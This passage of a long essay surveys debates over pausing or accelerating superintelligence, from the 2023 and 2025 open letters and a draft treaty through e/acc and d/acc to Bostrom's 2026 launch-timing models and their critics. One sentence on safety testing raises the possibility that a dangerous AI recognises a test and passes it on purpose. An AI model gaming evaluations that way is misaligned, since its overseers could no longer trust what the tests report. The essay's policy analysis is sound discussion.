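In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly to pause. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

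About 0.4% of the world's population dies in six months. So even if superintelligence would end all deaths, and only people alive today count, a six-month pause needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. McAleese's guess is that a pause lowers it by one point a year, or 0.5 points in six months.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They wanted a treaty under which countries would stop trying to build one, put large collections of AI chips under supervision and, as a last resort, destroy data centres that broke the rules.

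The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations used to train an AI.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
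| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, since better methods would make the limits useless.

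These rules are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful abilities and the American lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also wanted it in place before AI could automate AI research, and METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that little time is left to do that.

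The most popular call for restraint was a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

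Signers disagreed about what the statement called for. Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are fair, because the statement sets a safety standard if scientists can reach a consensus within a few years but amounts to a permanent prohibition if they never can. Under the statement, developers could still build narrower AI for medicine, energy and education in the meantime.

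### The case for speed in its own terms

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Its best-known founder was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue against central control.

1. Society is too complex for anyone to predict what a rule will do. Regulators have incomplete information and crude models.
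2. Societies improve by trying many things and putting more resources into whatever works.
3. The more variety there is, the faster they improve.
4. Central control reduces variety, so in the long run a controlled society falls behind a free one.

They support the third step with Fisher's theorem of natural selection, under which average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy is made up of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 10%. The faster firms gradually make up more of the economy, so the average growth rate, which starts at 6%, rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 6%, the average would stay at 6%.

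This is a good argument against many regulations, but like Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, it works only if people survive the failures they are supposed to learn from. Selection also favours whatever grows fastest, which may not be good for people.

That last point bothers Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, less than it would bother most people. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they want to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture more and more energy. One reader replied that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer patient untreated, because the body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. Even if physics favours such civilisations, that isn't a reason to want them.

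The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) based the case for speed more on human welfare. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he says, lasting growth has to come from technology, which he credits with having already dealt with famine, darkness and many diseases. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create to argue that blocking an invention mostly hurts the public. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

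His strongest example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for holding it back, and other writers estimate that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Few people blame regulators for these deaths, so regulators have little reason to count them.

However, Andreessen counts only the deaths that he says slowing AI would cause. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society and never discusses whether AI might kill people in large numbers. The Nordhaus figure also weakens his case, because a company that keeps only a small part of an invention's benefits may also bear only a small part of its harms, in which case the market will not restrain it.

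### Defensive acceleration and cheap precautions

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but not his indifference to danger. The d/acc research group describes Buterin's November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to the manifesto. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the name as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The approach is Bostrom's differential technological development with the added aim that the defences, such as vaccines and secure software, should not put one government or company in charge of everybody.

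Better vaccines and software would help against people who misuse AI but might do little against a superintelligence, which could find weaknesses its opponents had never thought of. Buterin therefore proposes two further measures. The first would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover either every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to favour one side.

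Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, deny that more safety has to mean slower progress. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, spending almost unlimited public money on that preparation. Their measures include:

- confidential reports to government and published safety plans
- protection for employees who report dangers
- independent audits and government tests of new models.

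Some supporters of regulation estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want regulators to be able to update definitions quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1.

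These measures are cheap, but the information they provide makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a new AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and reports would reveal the danger half the time. The risk falls to 5% if the government is able and willing to stop the AI, and stays at 10% otherwise. Stopping it might be very expensive, so the precautions postpone the choice between speed and safety and let people make it with better information.

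Winter and Bullock think treaties and moratoria are bad policy, and in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance of one becoming law soon. Their best argument is that governments take years to build the ability to regulate, but this applies equally to the ability to stop AI development. For example, governments could not start tracking the world's AI chips in the week of an emergency.

### Whether rivals would hold back too

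People who oppose a pause often say that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones carried on. Grace tests this with a game. Two players each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if either player builds, both may lose everything. The table shows the first player's gain or loss.

| Chance that building causes disaster | Neither builds | Only the first builds | Only the second builds | Both build |
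|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

With these invented payoffs, each player is better off building whatever the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, as in an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each is better off building only if the other builds. Above 90%, each should hold back even if the other builds.

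A 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a more realistic version. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Let a future led by one's own country be worth 1, a future led by the rival w, and extinction 0, with a shared future halfway between the first two. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + w)/2. Going slowly is then better whenever w is above about 0.11, so a country should rush only if it thinks its rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

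Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway. Expecting betrayal can also cause it, because each side rushes when it thinks the other will.

Even when a rival is certain to race, racing back may be a mistake. In another of Grace's models, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed, but half of any safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The best response there is to work only on safety, because a rival winning with some safety work is less dangerous than a race in which neither side does any.

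Even with good incentives to pause, countries would still need a way to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Inspectors would have some advantages, since only a few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide.

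Research on better methods is much easier to hide. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the first project might need between 17 months and nearly four years. A pause would probably slow this progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up.

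Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps longer, but doubts that it could do so for decades. Verifying that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. Buterin's soft pause fits this reasoning because it would cut computing power by 90% for only one or two years, and better methods would take more than two years to make up for the cut.

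### Whether a pause would end, and what it would be for

Yudkowsky says that superintelligence now or never is a false choice, and that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds. Grace also expects any delay to be temporary, but her own examples suggest it could still be long, since the strep A ban lasted about thirty years.

The 2025 statement's demand for scientific consensus could have a similar effect. In the earlier example of a single decision-maker, the best time to launch is after thirty years, when the launch risk has fallen from 20% to about 1%. If scientists agree only when the risk is down to 0.1%, people have to wait another 23 years. The chance of getting through both the wait and the launch then falls from 96.1% to 94.7%. Carlsmith makes the same objection to demands for a formal proof or near-unanimity.

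Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to continue. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model without building AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. In a pause between the United States and China, Carlsmith fears that any inspector might pass the other country's secrets to a hidden project at home. The countries could share everything, but then the leader would give up its lead. Without an agreed procedure for approval, nobody would know how the pause was supposed to end. Rather than a single long pause after which the race resumes, he would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of ability.

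How useful the time gained by a pause would be depends on who does the safety work. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people more intelligent first, so that those people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, even with AI helping on the biology, because enhanced people would still need to grow up and think at human speed. Brain emulations would be faster, but fewer than 500 people work directly on them. Carlsmith would rather have AI systems do the safety research, if people can make those systems trustworthy. That plan needs capable models and plenty of chips, so the strict limits that make a long ban easier to enforce could also prevent the research that would allow it to end.

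Extra time can help in less planned ways. Grace points out that each year of delay gives humanity eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. An AI Impacts post argues that care would be worthwhile even without a risk of extinction, because the first advanced systems shape later ones and some possible futures are much better than others.

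A pause can also do harm. Enforcing it might concentrate power in one international project or one dominant country, and could let authoritarian governments catch up with democratic ones. Carlsmith thinks people who fear extinction have dismissed these harms too quickly. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists other ways a pause can fail. Carlsmith still concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years, because the safety gain needed to justify this, between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, seems easy to achieve at first.

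Some people would die during those years. Yudkowsky recommends ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. But Carlsmith notes that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the danger of dying during the wait, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

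AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Given that assumption, fear of losing to a rival cannot explain the support for faster progress. Models have improved greatly since the survey.

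The American public seems more cautious. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. Only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" (quoted in plex, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025). According to Hardin, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll does not support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because people who did not choose the 5% option may have been unsure, or may have wanted fast development with some rules. The institute also campaigns for the policy it asked about. But AP-NORC, a polling organisation that does not campaign for it, likewise found in October 2026 that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

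Polls like these, which find support for slower progress, do not establish what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for cancer or ageing. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for such a cure, or asked the families. Grace argues that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so making them slow down does not take away anything they were entitled to.

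Andreessen would answer that nobody asked the sick whether they accept a pause. This is true, and some people who might have lived will die under either choice. The two cases still differ, because a patient may accept a 20% chance of death from an operation for themselves but not on behalf of their neighbours, and the danger from superintelligence can't be confined to volunteers. Someone who objects to a pause on behalf of the sick has to explain why the needs of the sick entitle a company to risk other people's lives.

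Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because one objector could then stop anything, including a power station. Societies usually let public authorities limit the risk that companies may impose. Carlsmith wants AI companies to convince a neutral third party that they meet clear safety standards, with evidence at least as detailed as the nuclear and airline industries provide. Scher and colleagues add that those industries guard against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill far fewer people.

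A national regulator represents only its own country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even strong support among them would not be humanity's consent, and future generations cannot vote. A ban has the same problem, because under the draft treaty the United States and China are the founding members of the council in charge. The governments of about a fifth of the world's people would at first decide how long everyone else must wait.

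## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, Bostrom looks for the launch date for superintelligence that would give people alive today the longest and best lives. The paper takes only the person-affecting view, so it leaves out the future generations to whom he had given overwhelming weight in *Astronomical Waste*. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as infinite ethics and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

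Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the patient dies. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but may die first. Bostrom responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The surgery comparison represents the danger of waiting fairly, but it is misleading about consent.

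### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

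(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This figure assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. The choice is also artificial, because people who decline to launch today can still launch later.

### How long to wait

In the next model people choose a date, and safety work lowers the risk while they wait. The model uses these symbols:

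- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- t* is the best number of years to wait.

If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

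E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

In other words, people should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower. This rule is close to Binder's, but uses the ordinary death rate in place of the danger to civilisation.

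Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. Then t* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.5 × 0.130/0.0243], or 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19%, and 21% of today's population has died. A person alive today has a 64% chance of living through both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch is immediate. Average remaining life rises from 700 years to about 910. Waiting another year at that point would lower the launch risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who would otherwise have survived the launch would die during that year.

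| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These waits match the ones Bostrom published, except the one for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. His table gives that wait as 14.3 years, but a commenter on LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, recalculated it and found that 14.3 was a typing error for 31.4.

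The best wait before launch is shorter when safety progress is very slow or very fast than when it is moderate. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. If the risk falls by 90% a year, nearly all the improvement comes within two years, so waiting longer gains little. For a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

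The death rate in the model makes the calculated wait too short. For a population of 8.2 billion, 2.5% a year means about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. A constant rate gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies that many of today's young people will die in the next decade. With the actual death rate of 0.77%, the best wait in the example is about 20 years, and the risk at launch is 6%. Since that rate will rise as today's population ages, the right answer on Bostrom's other assumptions is between 9 and 20 years.

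Another commenter called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and thought that a million would favour launching immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But even if a successful launch made people immortal, the best wait in the example would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because people would still want better odds of success. The wait would change much more, rising to 19.5 years, if people could expect 60 more years after the launch instead of 1,400. So the possibility that even superintelligence could not cure ageing is a strong reason for patience.

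### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about years that are far away, so Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year on top of the chance of dying. The 1,400 years are then worth 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth 18. Discounting shrinks the possible gain much more than the possible loss, so people who discount future years should wait longer to launch.

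Next he supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier date. This effect is limited because people still have to reach that life, and even an infinitely good one would leave a wait of 3.6 years in the example. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people care less about life after the launch if it is only longer, so they wait, but they want it to begin soon if it is also far better.

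Finally, he allows for risk aversion about length of life. Research in health economics suggests that the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. In his main version, x years are worth x^0.74, so doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and immediate death.

The table adds each change to the ones above it and keeps the example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column applies the same assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

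| Version | Best wait | Risk at launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| With life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| With risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

The best wait is fairly stable, but the 97% is not. Ordinary discounting alone cuts it by more than half.

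### A pause once the system exists

So far the models have assumed that safety improves at a constant rate and that people could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom drops both assumptions. He expects a burst of rapid progress once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. Progress slows again as they run out of easy problems. One of his eight scenarios has these stages:

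| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before human-level AI exists | 5 years | 10% |
| First work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Further work with the system's help | 1 year | 25% |
| Harder problems | 5 years | 10% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% |

If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 30% by the time human-level AI arrives, 21% after the first few months of work on the real system, and 15% a year later. In Bostrom's model, the best choice at that point is to launch, after a pause of 1.3 years. Across all eight scenarios, the best pause ranges from zero to 6.3 years.

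These lengths come largely from the assumptions. Bostrom gives results for 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and a pause is best in 44 of them. In 32 of the 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, because that is when safety progress suddenly slows. Nobody knows whether the first burst of progress would last four months or four years, or whether it would happen at all. The calculation therefore supports pausing while safety is improving quickly, which is sensible, but it provides no way to know how long that will be.

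If people in the same scenario could also choose how soon human-level AI arrives, the best plan would be to skip the first five years and pause for 4.1 years with the real system. The launch would come 2.2 years earlier than it otherwise would, with a risk of about 20% instead of 15%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to human-level AI and then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it.

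The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. In one scenario, where human-level AI already exists and the launch risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would fall to 2.6 years if dangerous uses of AI doubled the death rate, and rise to 18 years if medicine lowered the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch.

One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could change his conclusions more than almost anything else. Another thought that preserving people's bodies or brains for later revival was a much safer gamble on a longer life, because its failure would not kill anyone else. Bostrom replied that better preservation methods and better medicine for ageing would each be a good reason to wait longer. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods work, but hardly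 anyone uses them, and progress against ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine for ageing, which is another reason to pause late.

### Letting safety tests decide

If the launch date is fixed in advance, people can't use what they learn along the way to change it. In his last model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. The risk might be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk, for example, fails a test 30% of the time.

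The average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to 24% if the system passes or rises to 64% if it fails. The best policy is to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%, because people wait less time to launch systems that keep passing.

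Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and pass it on purpose.

### Old and young, sick and healthy

The best launch date for the average person may suit hardly anyone, because people's death rates differ. In the basic example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, which is typical at about 85, should want to wait only four months. Someone with a 0.3% chance, like many healthy people in their forties, should want to wait thirty years.

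People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worse off. Bostrom argues this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

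It is less obvious whether the old count as worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That would give priority to the young and favour a much later launch. He rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even today, many old people want to live longer. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

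The argument from justice also assumes that the worse off would get the benefits. A commenter imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires received the treatment. If each of them lived 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. The poor would share the risk of the launch and gain nothing.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that these models do not by themselves support any policy, since nobody controls the date of superintelligence. An attempt to delay it may fail or have other effects. He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

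- The pause comes too early, and people who found it pointless refuse to pause again when it matters.
- Developers ignore the campaign, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
- Regulators write rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
- The work moves underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries.
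- An exemption for national security moves AI into the military, with more secrecy and a greater risk of a coup.
- The campaign convinces governments that AI is strategically vital, and they race harder.
- Countries that sign an agreement cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- A recession follows, and people fight harder over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
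- Governments build a system of enforcement that leads towards totalitarianism.
- Chips and methods keep improving, so AI jumps ahead when the pause ends, or becomes dangerous even on home computers.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or companies and officials close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

A commenter objected that many of these are failures to pause, and that a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and methods. That would deal with the overhang, but anyone who campaigns for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one. The list is harder to use because Bostrom gives no probabilities and no matching list of the ways hurrying could go wrong. Some of the dangers may be smaller than they sound. For example, companies ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, but more people signed the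 stronger statement of 2025.

Bostrom suggests two reasons why a pause might never end. First, people may keep putting off an unpleasant moment, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Second, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so they would prefer to wait a few decades. By then, another group with the same interests would have replaced them.

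The basic model does not have this problem, because the risk falls during the year, so a nine-year wait becomes an eight-year wait a year later. A commenter thought the models did have it, reasoning that a model that gives a three-year wait this year would give the same wait next year.

The danger of a pause also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work. This requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he thought the leaders were only a few months apart, so it would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strict worldwide ban would be the hardest to evade and the most likely to become permanent, while a loose one would leave the work to the least cooperative countries. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thought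 they might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Objections to leaving out future people

Most of the argument on LessWrong was about whose interests count in the paper. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared its moral view to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He thought that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he did not consider the view correct all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view and therefore worth studying separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. Habryka countered with climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments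 plan decades or centuries ahead.

Both descriptions of governments are partly true, but neither shows that voters would accept a large risk of extinction. A government can spend very little on the distant future and still be unwilling to take that risk.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate study of existential risk, which he had planned but might never write.

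That reply does not fully answer the objection. If people alive today want humanity to continue, a view that counts existing people's wishes should count that wish too. Counting it could change the result a lot. The commenter who found the typing error also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%, and people can still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

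Kulveit also feared that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed and forget its narrow assumptions. A few days later, Clark (2026) headed a summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* with the message that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The summary also mentions pausing at the very end, but the heading omits that the paper considers only people alive today.

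In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, makes a similar complaint more angrily. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this part first. He also thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, although he cites no survey.

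Haggstrom is right that launching at once can be the best choice in the model even with a 95% risk, but this happens only if safety never improves and people do not discount the future. If they discount it at 3%, the best choice in that case is never to launch.

Haggstrom's other main objection is that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers launch. On LessWrong, Bostrom said that an analysis of the consequences can inform the choice no matter who has the right to make it, just as a patient can ask about the odds before deciding on surgery. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone permission to act on the result.

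Other readers agreed with Bostrom. One went further, arguing that giving full weight to every possible future person makes the billions now alive count for almost nothing. This commenter considered a pause that delays cures a serious harm, like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. Another replied that the delay would be a lost benefit and not a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. Patients would die during the delay under either description. The first commenter also admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Another supporter saw superintelligence as the most promising way out of a period of many other existential risks.

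### What the 97% measures

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also mean the expected share of people who die at the launch. One commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would consider the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations would consider the second worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

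Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone has the same chance of each outcome.

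These are good answers about the 97%, but the commenter pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic model is when the risk is still 32%. A launch that was certain to kill about a third of humanity would get the same score under that model.

Bostrom also counts only the risk of death. He notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of building one. Several readers replied that it, or the people who controlled it, might do something worse than kill people, such as keep them in permanent servitude. In the models, everything after a failed launch has a value of zero. If half of all failures instead led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, the break-even risk in the first model would fall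 from 97% to 65%.

### What changes if future people count

On the impersonal view, the relevant risk during a delay is the danger to civilisation, not the ordinary death rate. If that danger is 0.08% a year, as in the earlier estimate, the best wait in Bostrom's main example rises from 9.4 years to about 40, and the risk at launch is 0.8% instead of 19%.

His case against giving up superintelligence forever holds up better, since the impersonal view also counts against a permanent ban. Both views also support changing the launch date in response to test results. Several of the listed ways a pause can backfire become more serious on the impersonal view, especially totalitarian control and a pause that never ends, because their effects could outlast everyone now alive.

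A late pause is also still optimal, but "slow to berth" would mean a much longer wait. In the five-stage scenario, the best pause after human-level AI arrives would last about fifty years instead of 1.3, and the launch risk at the end would be about 4%. It is doubtful that anyone could enforce such a long pause.

"Swift to harbor" fares worst. If people skipped the first five years in that scenario, they would lose the 10% annual fall in risk during those years. They would have to make up the lost reduction at the end, when risk falls by only 2% a year, so the launch would come about 21 years later at the same level of risk. On the impersonal view, hurrying to human-level AI makes sense only if it brings something besides an earlier date, such as a lead long enough to make the pause possible.

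## Proposals to pace frontier AI, June to December 2026

Nine months after Bostrom recommended moving quickly to human-level AI and then slowing down, Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed training new models, and their chief executives wanted limits on the whole industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to that view in stages.

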